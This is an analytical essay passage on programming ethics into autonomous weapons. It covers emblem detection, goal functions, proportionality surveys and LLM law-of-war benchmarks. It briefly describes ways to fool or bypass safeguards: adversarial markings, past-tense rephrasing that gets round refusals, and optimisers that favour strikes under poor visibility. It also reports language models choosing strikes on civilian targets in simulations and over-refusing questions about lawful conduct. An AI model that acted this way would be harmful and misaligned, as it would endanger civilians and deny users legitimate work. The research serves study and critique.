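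Sparrow does not settle whether "reliable" means as good as actual soldiers, as good as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or nearly perfect. When he wrote, even the best computer vision could not recognise objects in real time from a moving machine, and that part of his case is now dated. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) answers the objection that autonomous weapons can't pick up the subtle cues of surrender, and concludes that modern ones are a step towards less brutal warfare despite "very real limitations". Better vision helps machines recognise hands and turrets more than it helps them judge intentions.

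### False crosses and altered ones

An enemy can also paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, a war crime, and that it may help the attacker. Planners can check suspicious emblems with the Red Cross, and wide-area surveillance can detect new ones as they appear. This is also why their weapon responds only to unexpected emblems. If the planners know that a cross is false, they record this before launch so that the weapon ignores it, and the decision is logged for later review.

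That should work for a depot that has displayed a false emblem for a week. It is little use against a truck painted this morning, and a munition that searches for its own targets will meet many vehicles that no planner has considered. Commanders can also use the word "unexpected" to get round the protection. An officer who wants to hit a real hospital can mark its emblem as expected, and the weapon will attack it, though the log may later help to convict the officer.

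Galliott and Scholz also argue that a target that damages or blinds the weapon's seeker in self-defence isn't behaving like a humanitarian object, so MinAI isn't needed. But an air-defence battery may jam the seeker while the hospital next to it plays no part. A blinded MinAI weapon can't detect a red cross and will attack as ordered, unless designers add a rule that it must abort when its seeker is blinded.

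Subtle markings could also fool a weapon. In one experiment, researchers put markings that looked like ordinary wear on a stop sign, and a neural network classified it as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign every time. Similar markings could keep a weapon from detecting a red cross that looks only weathered to people. Someone could also paint an emblem that only the weapon can detect. That would defeat the cross-check with the Red Cross, because nobody would notice an emblem to ask about.

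Galliott and Scholz rely on a 2017 rebuttal by Jiajun Lu and colleagues. The first experiment had tested a classifier, which names the object in a picture already cropped around it. A weapon would need a detector, which has to find the object in the whole scene. Lu's group showed the altered signs to standard detectors, which recognised them as stop signs every time. The rebuttal shows that the original result was less alarming than it seemed. But Lu's group tested particular detectors and one way of altering signs, and wrote in the title that detectors aren't "(currently)" fooled. Galliott and Scholz call for further research, and they want MinAI's code and training images to be open to everyone so that researchers can find and repair weaknesses. That would also give an enemy a copy of the detector to practise on.

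### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyiba elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that there was still no complete list of the dead. Cohen's sources say early US reviews indicated that the US was responsible, though President Trump has cast doubt on the evidence.

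Press accounts mostly blame old data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and that US officers drew up the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) cites sources who said the military may have mistaken the building for a military site. According to Cohen's sources, senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date, because they were in a hurry to supply targets.

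The role of AI is more disputed. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that a Pentagon investigation found AI-assisted targeting to be a contributing factor. Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Press reports describe Maven as a targeting aid that leaves the decision to strike to people, not as an autonomous weapon. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue that human oversight of such systems, including those in Iran, is often nominal, partly because people defer to the software. If so, this is a problem for MinAI, which depends on people to choose targets well.

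MinAI is meant for cases like an unexpected school at the target, and Galliott and Scholz suggest programming the locations of schools into weapons. But if the weapon had carried a list drawn from the same database as the target, the building would have been listed as part of a naval base, and the strike would have gone ahead. A list can catch this error only if its compilers use other information, such as school registers or recent satellite images. Such information may have existed. A source in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says that a separate surveillance tool picked up the changes at the site, but that they never reached the database.

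Even an independent list goes out of date. If 1 per cent of the buildings in a region change their use each year, about 10 per cent of a ten-year-old list is wrong. A weapon that recognised protected sites on arrival would not depend on anyone's records, but schools don't usually have an identifying symbol, such as a red cross, on the roof, so the weapon would have to recognise a schoolyard from above shortly before impact.

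A rule about the age of the evidence addresses the reported failure better than a list of forbidden targets. The weapon could refuse to attack a building unless someone had verified its use within, say, the past thirty days. An outdated record would then prevent an attack that a list of protected sites could let through. But this is a positive requirement, which MinAI was meant to avoid. The rule would also depend on careful verification, and staff with hundreds of targets to approve on the first day of a war might renew the dates without looking at the pictures.

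## Can goals and rules of thumb fill what the rules leave open?

The prohibitions in Arkin's governor or a MinAI list leave a munition with many decisions, such as which of two permitted vehicles to hit and whether to use its remaining fuel for another look at the truck. Designers can settle these with heuristics, or rules of thumb. They can also give the machine a goal and let it work out how to achieve it.

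### When to stop looking

Suppose the munition has fuel for another twenty minutes, and its designers have given it these heuristics:

- Consider only what could happen inside the blast radius within the next five minutes.
- Take the first attack position whose expected harm is below a set limit.
- If the certainty that the target is an armoured vehicle is between 0.80 and 0.95, circle and look again.
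- If it is still in doubt when five minutes of fuel remain, hold fire and fly to a safe place to come down.

The first heuristic keeps the munition from deliberating endlessly like Dennett's robots, but it leaves out a fire that spreads to a fuel depot after ten minutes. The second saves time but may miss a position that would have harmed fewer people.

The third can make a wrongful strike more likely, even though it looks cautious, because the munition can keep looking until a score allows it to attack. Suppose a tractor usually scores about 0.85 but has a 5 per cent chance of scoring above the 0.95 threshold on any one look. If the errors on different looks are unrelated, the chance that at least one of ten looks passes the threshold is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. In practice, software that misidentifies a tractor once will probably do so again from a similar angle, so the errors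 would be related and the increase smaller. Designers can avoid most of the problem by making the munition combine the scores from all its looks instead of acting on the highest one.

### What exact answers would cost

Designers accept such shortcuts because exact answers can take far too long to compute. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke gives the example of a salad bar. A customer who picks every ingredient that tastes good by itself finishes quickly, but may end up with ingredients that clash, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. To be sure of the best salad, the customer would have to consider every combination, and each extra ingredient doubles the number.

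The effects of strikes combine in the same way. A swarm of munitions might cover an area with 30 possible targets, including two bridges. Destroying either bridge does civilians little harm while the other stands, but destroying both cuts a town off from its hospital. Software that scores each target separately needs only 30 calculations, but it may approve both strikes. Checking every combination takes about 1.07 billion calculations, and with 60 targets it would take about 37 years at a billion combinations per second. Checking only pairs is a sensible compromise that takes 435 calculations for 30 targets and catches the two bridges. However, it would miss the danger if the town had three bridges and was cut off only when all three were destroyed.

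Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the work grows this explosively with its size. Stenseke finds intractable problems in all three main families of moral theory. Consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, requires an agent to compare combinations of actions and predict their effects in a changing world that it only partly sees. Deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties, lets the agent ignore most consequences. But very general rules, opponents who adapt, and the logic and meaning of the rules all bring back hard calculations, and some of the questions are undecidable. Virtue ethics, which is about good character, is difficult because an agent must learn so much from experience. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and recommends hybrids of rules and consequences.

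These results mostly concern the worst case and how the amount of computation grows with the size of the problem. A single munition with one warhead and four candidate vehicles has so few options that it could probably compare them all. The harder problem for it is predicting what each strike would do. Intractability matters more for swarms and campaigns, where software would plan many strikes together.

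### Planning when moral theories disagree

Heuristics can also guide a search among plans when people disagree about which moral theory is right. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, use the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure of hypothetical retrospection, which checks, for each way a decision could turn out, whether there would be good reason to regret the decision. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. It will have reason to regret the missed chance if it makes the beauty product, but not if it researches the drug and fails, because it knowingly accepted a reasonable risk.

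The planning algorithm has four main steps.

1. People describe the possible states, the actions, the probabilities and a time limit. They also choose the moral theories and rank them, with ties allowed.
2. The software explores plans from the starting state, guided by rough estimates of how well things could go from each later state. It discards a plan if another is at least as good by every standard and better by one.
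3. For each remaining plan, it lists every way the plan could turn out, with its probability.
4. An outcome counts against a plan if a different plan could have avoided the wrong and was less likely to commit it. The software adds up the probabilities of such outcomes for each theory and picks the plan with the lowest total, which is called its non-acceptability.

The test case was civilian. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and may die before a delivery arrives in 200 minutes. He could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who would then run a smaller risk of dying. When the software ranked the two lives equally, Hal stole the insulin. This plan had a non-acceptability of 0.109 because he might take the insulin and die anyway. When Carla's life ranked first, Hal stayed at home. With an absolute rule against stealing added at equal rank, Hal still stole the insulin, but the figure rose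 to 0.237. With a softer rule that allowed theft with compensation, Hal left the larger of two sums of money and the figure was 0.147. However, that run also ranked Carla's life below Hal's, which lowers the figure by itself.

Each of the seven versions of the problem took less than a tenth of a second to solve on a laptop. But the problem had only 286 combinations of state and time, and the search still examined at least 243 of them, so the estimates saved little work. Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory to grow exponentially, and recommend the current algorithm only for small problems that need more ethical scrutiny.

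Suppose the munition can strike now, with a 20 per cent chance of killing ten medics, or wait for the truck to leave, with a 30 per cent chance of letting the armoured vehicle escape. If the theories "spare the medics" and "stop the vehicle" have equal rank, the totals are 0.2 for striking and 0.3 for waiting, so the munition strikes. The procedure counts how likely a regrettable outcome is under each theory, and here it ignores how bad the outcome would be. Ranking the medics first reverses the answer, because the risk of the vehicle escaping then no longer counts against waiting. The decision therefore depends on a moral ranking that people chose.

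### Scoring the outcomes

A goal function handles the size of a harm directly, by giving each outcome a number. This follows what *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes as the standard model of AI, in which "we define the objectives; and the machine does the rest". A very simple goal function for a strike is

score = military value − w × expected civilian harm

where w is the weight on civilian harm. Suppose one possible strike has a military value of 10 and an expected harm of 3, and a smaller one has a value of 5 and an expected harm of 1. Holding fire scores 0.

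| Weight on civilian harm | Larger strike | Smaller strike | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Larger strike |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | Smaller strike |
| 6 | −8 | −1 | Hold fire |

The sensor data, the predictions and the software are the same in every row, and the weight alone determines whether the munition makes the larger strike, makes the smaller one or leaves. Changing the other numbers can also change the choice. With a weight of 4, if an officer raised the value of the larger strike from 10 to 14, its score would rise from −2 to 2, which is higher than the smaller strike's score.

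How the software handles uncertainty is also a moral choice. If a strike worth 10 has a 90 per cent chance of harming nobody and a 10 per cent chance of causing a harm of 20, its expected harm is 2. With harm given a weight of 4, the strike's average score is 10 − (4 × 2) = 2, so it goes ahead. Software that judges each option by its worst outcome would score the same strike at 10 − (4 × 20) = −70.

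### Who sets the weights

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, have worked out who might set these numbers for the armed forces. In *Governing ethical and effective behaviour intelligent systems*, Elands, Huizing and colleagues argue that somebody has to make trade-offs when rules conflict. They want the system to decide as qualified people would if they had enough time and information.

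In the proposed scheme, the legislature writes an ethical goal function that includes the law of war, and publishes it so that outsiders can criticise it. The government and military authorities set the strategic goals and rules of engagement for a mission. The commander then writes a mission goal function within those limits, and can ask the system what it would do in hypothetical scenarios. The system finds the course of action with the best score and explains it, and the commander approves or vetoes it. The system must never change its own goals. Afterwards, courts can examine who specified what, and the legislature revises the ethical function as society and technology change.

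This divides the work sensibly, since an elected body has a better claim than a programmer to decide how to weigh civilian lives against military gains. But the veto is weaker than it looks, because anyone who intervenes against a plan derived from the goal function may have to justify it to the judicial authorities. That could deter a reckless officer, but also one who has noticed something the function leaves out. Approving a plan also lets the commander choose the target only if the plan names one, such as a particular vehicle; if it just names an area to search, the goal function still determines the target.

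Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, explain how a society might build the ethical function. They reject functions that score only the final state of the world, because people also care about who did what to whom. Their function scores a whole transition, from a state s through an action a to a new state s′:

U(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ)

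Each Cᵢ is a group of measurable factors, such as physical harm or legality. Person n gives that group a weight wᵢⁿ and chooses a curve fᵢⁿ that sets how fast its importance grows. Each person's weights add up to 1, like a vote that can be split, and the function adds up everyone's scores. People can disagree about the weights, but they have to agree on the list of factors, the method of adding up and a way of checking the results, such as public satisfaction with the system. Before deployment, people would watch or experience simulated events while researchers measured how pleasant or unpleasant the events were for them. Society would then update the function regularly, just as it holds regular elections.

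Gros, Kester and colleagues tested this idea early on with cars. In *Modelling Societal Preferences for Automated Vehicle Behaviour with Ethical Goal Functions*, they asked 89 Dutch students to judge scenarios that differed in six factors, including physical harm, legality and moral responsibility. The weights they inferred from the answers predicted the students' choices 63.8 per cent of the time. This is a start, but a function that often gets the choices of its own respondents wrong is a shaky basis for lethal decisions.

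The comparison with elections is also misleading for war, because the civilians a weapon might hit in a war abroad have no vote on how much their lives weigh. On the road, the people who set the weights are also the people the cars might hit. Public satisfaction at home would be a poor check on the results, because a public can be satisfied with a weapon that kills many foreigners.

### Can anyone score proportionality?

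Commanders are already legally required to compare civilian harm with military advantage. A goal function could make that comparison explicit, but the law doesn't supply the weight it would need. *Disproportionate confusion about proportionality*, from the American policy institute JINSA, points out that an attack isn't unlawful just because the civilian harm slightly outweighs its military value. The harm has to be "excessive", which suggests a much larger imbalance. A programmer could allow for this by giving civilian harm a lower weight, but would need to know how much lower.

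*Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether experts know how many civilian deaths an attack can justify. The study surveyed 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 members of the American public. Participants read about attacks on an enemy's main headquarters and on a fairly small air base, and were told that no other way of gaining the same advantage would be less deadly. They then gave the largest number of civilian deaths that each attack could justify, or chose "none" or "almost any number".

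A report in Hebrew by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) gives the figures for those who named a number.

| | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half | Air base: median | Air base: middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |

The experts understood the principle. They mostly avoided the two extreme answers and on average allowed more deaths for the more valuable target. But they did not agree on numbers, and combat experience made no real difference among the officers. Americans gave higher figures than others and disagreed more among themselves.

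These answers imply weights. Assuming everyone attaches the same military value to the headquarters, an officer who would accept 30 deaths gives each death almost seven times as much weight as an officer who would accept 200. Among the academics, the ratio is ten. These ratios cover only the middle half of the answers, and in the example above, doubling the weight was enough to change the munition's choice. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan says of this weight that "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

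Part of the spread may have other causes. The lawyer Mordechai Kremnitzer, in a reply printed with the Hebrew report, suggests that participants also disagreed about how valuable the targets were. Blank, Corn and Jensen, criticising another survey, objected that such questions omit the context on which real decisions depend. The survey's author replied in Just Security that even with full context, somebody must still weigh lives against military gain. More context might also give political views more influence on these judgements. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon asked 331 legal experts about targeted killings and found that their judgements responded to the relevant facts but also correlated with their ideology.

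Kremnitzer thinks people can narrow the disagreement by expressing the military advantage as lives saved wherever possible, and by asking whether they would accept the same attack if an enemy made it and their own civilians died. Amichai Cohen, another lawyer who replied, doubts that proportionality was ever about a number. He thinks it protects civilians mainly through duties of care: gathering intelligence, planning to reduce harm, giving warnings where possible and investigating afterwards. If Cohen is right, designers should put most of their effort into requirements that a weapon or its users can visibly fail to meet, and less into setting the weight.

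The experts did converge on extreme cases, where the harm was tiny or enormous compared with the target's value. A weapon could therefore give harm the strictest weight that experts defend, and attack only when even that weight favours a strike. It would often hold fire, because most real attacks fall between the extremes. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan consider a similar policy of holding back in doubtful cases. They warn that this can also be morally harmful, because it can help an unjust enemy or expose civilians to attack, and suggest that states might adopt it only when their survival isn't at stake.

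### High scores for the wrong thing

Even with agreed weights, a goal function can only use quantities that the system can estimate, and these may poorly reflect what people care about. Suppose the software measures expected civilian harm by counting the civilians its camera detects near the target. On a clear day it detects three, and with a weight of 4 the strike scores 10 − 12 = −2. Through smoke it detects only one of the three, and the same strike scores 10 − 4 = 6. A system that searches for the best score will therefore tend to attack when visibility is poor, which no one wanted, even though it is following its goal exactly.

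*Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation. People also fail in this way. Elands and colleagues complain that armed forces often measure success by the number of sorties flown or munitions dropped, which is a poor indicator of whether the mission is succeeding. But a staff officer told to maximise sorties will usually notice when the flights become pointless, while an optimiser has no information about the purpose beyond the score.

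An enemy can also exploit the gap. Aliman and Kester warn that if a function omits something morally important, an attacker can construct a situation that the function scores wrongly. Their remedy, which helps against known gaps, is to include more of the relevant factors and keep revising the list. To account for the smoke, designers could estimate how many people normally use the street and have the system count unseen areas as occupied until it has checked them.

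Heuristics fail in a related way when the conditions behind them change. "Vehicles that travel in a column at night without lights are military" may work well as a rule along a front line. But families fleeing a besieged town also travel together, at night and without lights, and the rule then identifies them as military. The munition can't determine from the rule alone that it no longer holds. Designers can attach conditions, such as a date or a region, but someone has to foresee which conditions matter.

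As a partial safeguard, Elands and colleagues suggest combining the goal function with hard-coded red lines such as the rules of engagement. A red line against attacking people who have surrendered means that no military value, however large, can outweigh their protection, but it works only when the system recognises the surrender. They acknowledge that their claims for the whole framework still need testing.

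### Does a sum misrepresent ethics?

Some critics think better proxies and weights would not address the main problem. Schwarz and Renic object to machines taking over a role that used to depend on human judgement, and a goal function goes further by representing that judgement as arithmetic. Subtracting harm from military value requires a common unit, and there is no obvious one for a captured hill and a dead child. In *Analogy at War*, Noll (2013) similarly observes that the legal principle of proportionality presupposes some third thing to which civilian losses and military advantage can both be related.

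Adding up harms also has consequences that few people accept. Kolker and colleagues note that if an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are exactly as bad as one death. HCSS, a Dutch think tank, also warns in a 2025 policy note that if software increasingly guides assessments of proportionality, commanders may lose some of their ability to make judgements in context, and approve attacks that are justified by an algorithm but not by law.

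Defenders have answers to the first two points. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that a function can express rules as well as totals, so designers don't have to trade ten injuries for a death. It also replies that powerful AI will arguably force us to choose between things that have no common measure. In war the choice is already unavoidable. A commander who approves the strike on the headquarters has accepted some number of deaths even if nobody writes it down, and writing it down lets others object to it.

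That is a good argument for making the weights public, but a less persuasive one for letting a weapon apply them. A goal function applies the same exchange rate to every encounter until somebody changes it, whereas a commander can notice that a case is different and isn't committed to the rate used in an earlier one. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical sequel to the experiment, responds to the experts' disagreement by turning to virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the people who decide. A weapon has no such character, so this approach would leave the hard cases to the weapon's users.

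## What does a weapon learn from examples or written instructions?

Some philosophers think a weapon could acquire something like a character by learning from examples, much as children do. Designers who use this approach choose a training method and examples instead of writing rules or deciding how much weight to give civilian harm.

### From labelled pictures to a boundary

Suppose developers want the munition to recognise ambulances. They collect pictures of ten ambulances and ten army trucks, and label each ambulance +1 and each truck −1. To keep the arithmetic small, the software measures only two things in each picture: whether a red cross is visible (c, which is 1 or 0) and how white the vehicle is (w, from 0 to 1). It combines them using three adjustable numbers, a, b and k:

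score = a × c + b × w + k

A positive score means "ambulance". Training then has four steps.

1. The software starts with arbitrary values for a, b and k.
2. It scores every picture and measures how far each score is from the label.
3. It shifts each of the three numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the total squared error.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the error stops shrinking.

All ten ambulances happen to be white and all ten trucks green. In two of the ambulance pictures, the cross is out of view on the far side. Training ends at a = 0, b = 2 and k = −1, so the score is 2w − 1, which matches all 20 labels exactly. The cross gets no weight because, unlike whiteness, it doesn't predict every label.

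| Vehicle | Cross visible | Whiteness | Score | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White ambulance | 1 | 1 | +1 | Ambulance |
| Green army truck | 0 | 0 | −1 | Truck |
| Green ambulance | 1 | 0 | −1 | Truck |
| White delivery van | 0 | 1 | +1 | Ambulance |

The decision boundary is the set of cases where the score is zero, which here means a whiteness of 0.5. The munition would therefore treat any vehicle that is more than half white as an ambulance. This rule followed from the pictures, labels, formula and measure of error that the developers chose, but they did not choose the rule itself. The software would correctly classify any further pictures from the same collection, but if an army had painted 30 of its 100 ambulances green, the software would miss all 30.

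Adding two pictures of green ambulances with visible crosses would fix this. Training would then give the cross and the white paint equal weights of about 1.02, and a green ambulance would score about +0.18. But the developers would have to suspect that colour matters before they knew which pictures to add. This is a milder form of the problem with full codification, because they must still foresee what could vary but not how to weigh it.

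In this example, anyone can read the rule off the three numbers. A real image classifier starts from thousands of pixel values and may have millions of weights, most of which don't correspond to anything people have a name for. Its developers know how they trained it and how it performed on the pictures they tried. Danaher's reply to the anti-codifiability thesis relied on training's ability to find rules that nobody has written, but as a result, the developers haven't read the rules their classifier follows.

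### Howard's virtuous machines

*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, by the philosopher Don Howard, proposes using training for much more than recognising ambulances. Howard accepts that rules like Arkin's can't cover every contingency, and wants to supplement them with machines that learn "habits of moral response", an idea from virtue ethics. The machines would learn through neural networks, which are layers of adjustable weights like the ones above.

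Arkin objects that such a network is a black box, so the robot couldn't reconstruct a justification for its choices and its operator couldn't reliably predict them. Howard replies that people are somewhat unpredictable too, and that they mostly rationalise after the fact when pressed for reasons. Researchers are also finding ways to extract rules and explanations from trained networks.

This is a fair answer to anyone who expects more self-knowledge from machines than from soldiers, but it doesn't help a commander who must decide beforehand whether to launch. A rationalisation can also be false. After a strike on a green ambulance, an explanation module might report that no cross was visible, when the cross was in plain view but didn't affect the decision.

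Others object that there is no agreed morality to teach. Howard answers that moral diversity among robots would be as valuable as it is among people, and that international law already provides agreement about war. Care robots in Saudi Arabia and North America might rightly differ about touching patients, but both regions accept the main principles of the Geneva Conventions. The appeal to law works well for clear prohibitions but badly for proportionality, where the officers and academics whom Statman and colleagues surveyed would have given contradictory labels to the same attack. An army that copies one trained network into 10,000 munitions also won't have the moral diversity that Howard values.

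The comparison with children also makes the machine's training look better than it is. Parents correct a child for years, in many situations, and can ask what the child was thinking. The munition's developers have a limited stock of real and simulated attacks, each with a label that somebody chose.

### Schieman's approximate rule

Schieman doubts that machines can easily follow the law of war but has some sympathy for training them, since a machine that complied with the law without representing it might leave all sides better off than human soldiers do. But Schieman argues that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct would not learn that deliberately attacking civilians is always illegal. At best it would learn a very similar rule, such as never attacking them "other things being equal", which Schieman considers vastly different morally from never attacking them at all.

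In the ambulance example, "spare white vehicles" and "spare ambulances" agree on all 20 pictures, so nothing in the training distinguishes them. More pictures would eliminate many rival rules, but, as with McDowell's pupil who learned to "add 2", no finite set of cases eliminates all of them. A network that adds up evidence has no feature that must always be decisive, so if it learned to choose attacks directly, a strong enough sign of military value could outweigh a red cross.

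A written red line prevents that kind of trade, so the remaining errors are in recognising what the line protects. But the software that recognises medical vehicles is itself trained, and it may have learned to identify white vehicles rather than medical ones.

Schieman also makes a more philosophical objection, drawing on Paul Boghossian's account of rule-following. An agent follows a rule only if it accepts the rule and this acceptance explains what it does. Someone who happens to type with shoes on complies with an imaginary rule requiring shoes at the computer, but isn't following it. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe a related distinction by James Moor. An implicit ethical agent, such as an autopilot, is safe by design but has no ethical rule in its software, whereas an explicit one uses ethical premises in its decisions. A weapon that only learned from cases would be an implicit agent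 at most. The people it spares have little reason to care whether it follows a rule or merely complies. But if its compliance is accidental, past compliance is weak evidence of how it will act in the next case, which is what a commander needs to know.

Schieman also expects trained networks to cope with cases between familiar ones but to struggle when the context shifts even slightly. Language models are a good test of this because their training includes the text of the law as well as examples.

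### Orders in ordinary words

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, and then to follow instructions. People can give it the rules for a mission in plain English. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) does this for a simulated checkpoint. The software retrieves rules from a numbered list and gives them to the model, and a second model checks the first model's decision against them. One rule forbids lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. Another requires "defensive monitoring" whenever intent is ambiguous.

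The commander doesn't have to codify "hostile intent" or "ambiguous" in terms of sensor readings, but the model's training then determines what those words mean in practice. The model decides what counts as ambiguous using weights that nobody can read. Two models with the same list could therefore treat the same approaching car differently, and so could one model before and after an update.

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that militaries want agents built on language models precisely because they interpret. Older systems could pursue only the goals programmed into them. A commander could tell one of these agents that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks. The agent could compare all the sensor data, find a patch of blue in three camera feeds that matches the hostage's clothes, and identify the truck that probably holds the hostage. It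 could also direct other sensors to look again without asking anyone. In January 2026 the US Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people command autonomous vehicles in plain language.

Davidovic concludes that initiative and interpretation move from people to the system, so human judgement has little effect at those stages, and that armed forces can't justify using some of these agents in lethal operations. Davidovic admits that it is unclear how far such uses have progressed. The conclusion may be too strong for the hostage case, where a commander with enough time could ask to see the three pictures. It is much harder to dispute for an autonomous weapon, because nobody reviews the model's interpretation before the strike.

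### How well models apply the law

Refusing an openly unlawful order is the easiest task. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) tested eight models on 322 requests that plainly violated the law of war, such as asking how to disguise fighters as civilians. The requests covered all 161 rules in the ICRC's study of customary law. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every one. Mistral Large did worst, answering 36 and refusing the rest (88.8 per cent). With an added instruction that spelled out what the law prohibits, all eight models explained their refusals more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave an explained refusal to 98 per cent of requests, up from 25 per cent.

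*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) calls these results encouraging but fragile, because the violations were so obvious. A commander's order for the munition to attack armoured vehicles is lawful. The difficulty comes from the truck and the crew, which the order doesn't mention.

Knowing the rules is a slightly harder task. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested about 20 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on US manuals on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Scores were lower on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning. In one sample question, an attack with a "significant" military advantage will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm isn't excessive and the attacker takes feasible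 precautions. A model can choose this answer without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Johns and colleagues warn that high scores don't show that a model is ready for autonomous use.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on something closer to the real task. Each model drafted plans for 136 anonymised scenarios from conflicts since 1945, with complications such as human shields and military targets next to protected sites. Three language models then judged whether the plans were lawful, using checklists written by military lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92.0 per cent of the places where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0 per cent. The three large open models scored between 75.6 and 82.2 per cent, while three models small enough to fit on a laptop scored only 31.0 to 38.5 per cent. Disproportionate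 force made up 38 per cent of all violations, and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent.

All three judges were also among the models under test, which may have inflated their scores, and newer models would probably score higher. But the gap between large and small models is too wide for these factors to explain, and it matters for weapons because a munition that has lost its radio link can't reach a large model in a data centre. The small models took about half a minute per decision, far over the five-second limit that Li and colleagues set. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 made them only somewhat faster, and cut the compliance of Llama 3.2 3B from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent.

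The models also performed worse when conditions changed. Li and colleagues scored the tactical quality of each plan from 0 to 1, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.84 with complete information. It scored 0.74 with 40 per cent of the information missing and 0.52 with 60 per cent missing. Contradictory reports lowered the score more, to 0.48 when they replaced 40 per cent of the information. As the models lost information, they often relied on whatever was left, such as a comparison of troop numbers, even when the facts about civilians were missing. They did not generally become more cautious. The scores don't measure lawfulness, but a weapon that relied on partial information in this way would be dangerous near civilians.

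Developers trained models to refuse dangerous requests, but the models partly learned to refuse certain topics and phrasings instead. The commercial models in Li's study all refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the post-Soviet region, although the violence was similar. Johns and colleagues found that words such as "engage" seemed to trigger refusals of questions about lawful conduct. Mavi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people got round refusals by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

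In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) simulated 90 crises. In each, one model played six countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30. Gemini 2.5 struck at least one purely civilian target in about a sixth of its 30 crises, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA 3.1 in two thirds. Drinkall also used past attacks to estimate the expected civilian toll of strikes on civilian and dual-use targets. The average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

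These figures sound worse than they are. Half of the options on the menu were strikes, including ones on a hospital and a refugee camp, and there was no human group for comparison. Each run also allowed up to 252 actions, so LLaMA's average of 3.47 civilian strikes was less than 2 per cent of the possible total. But the law doesn't permit an occasional attack on a hospital, and a model that chooses one 2 per cent of the time has learned the prohibition as a rule that holds "other things being equal", as Schieman feared. The upward trend also gives reason to doubt tests that ask for a single decision.

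### What developers would agree to

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, took its position on military use in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026) reports that its proposed terms would keep a human in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions that leads to a lethal strike. Such a term would bar the Pentagon from using Claude as the decision system of an autonomous weapon. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that defence officials called such conditions unrealistic, because military operations unfold in grey zones, and demanded "any lawful use". Constantin's *Anthropic* (2026) describes court-released emails showing that the two sides were fighting over these guardrails, not access to the models.

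Anthropic refused to compromise on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and that the Pentagon began testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements.

Neither position establishes how well a model would choose targets. A company may refuse because its model is unreliable, on principle, or to protect its reputation. A licence for "any lawful use" limits what the user may do with the model, but doesn't make the model's own choices lawful. Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey add in *Testing the Limits* (2026) that companies' pre-release tests don't cover the law of war or military decision support. They also think that red lines around fully autonomous weapons set a very low bar, since the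 same companies help build tools that pick out targets for people to approve in seconds. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over reliance*, warn states not to rely too heavily on industry to make military AI "lawful by design".

### Trained judgement inside written limits

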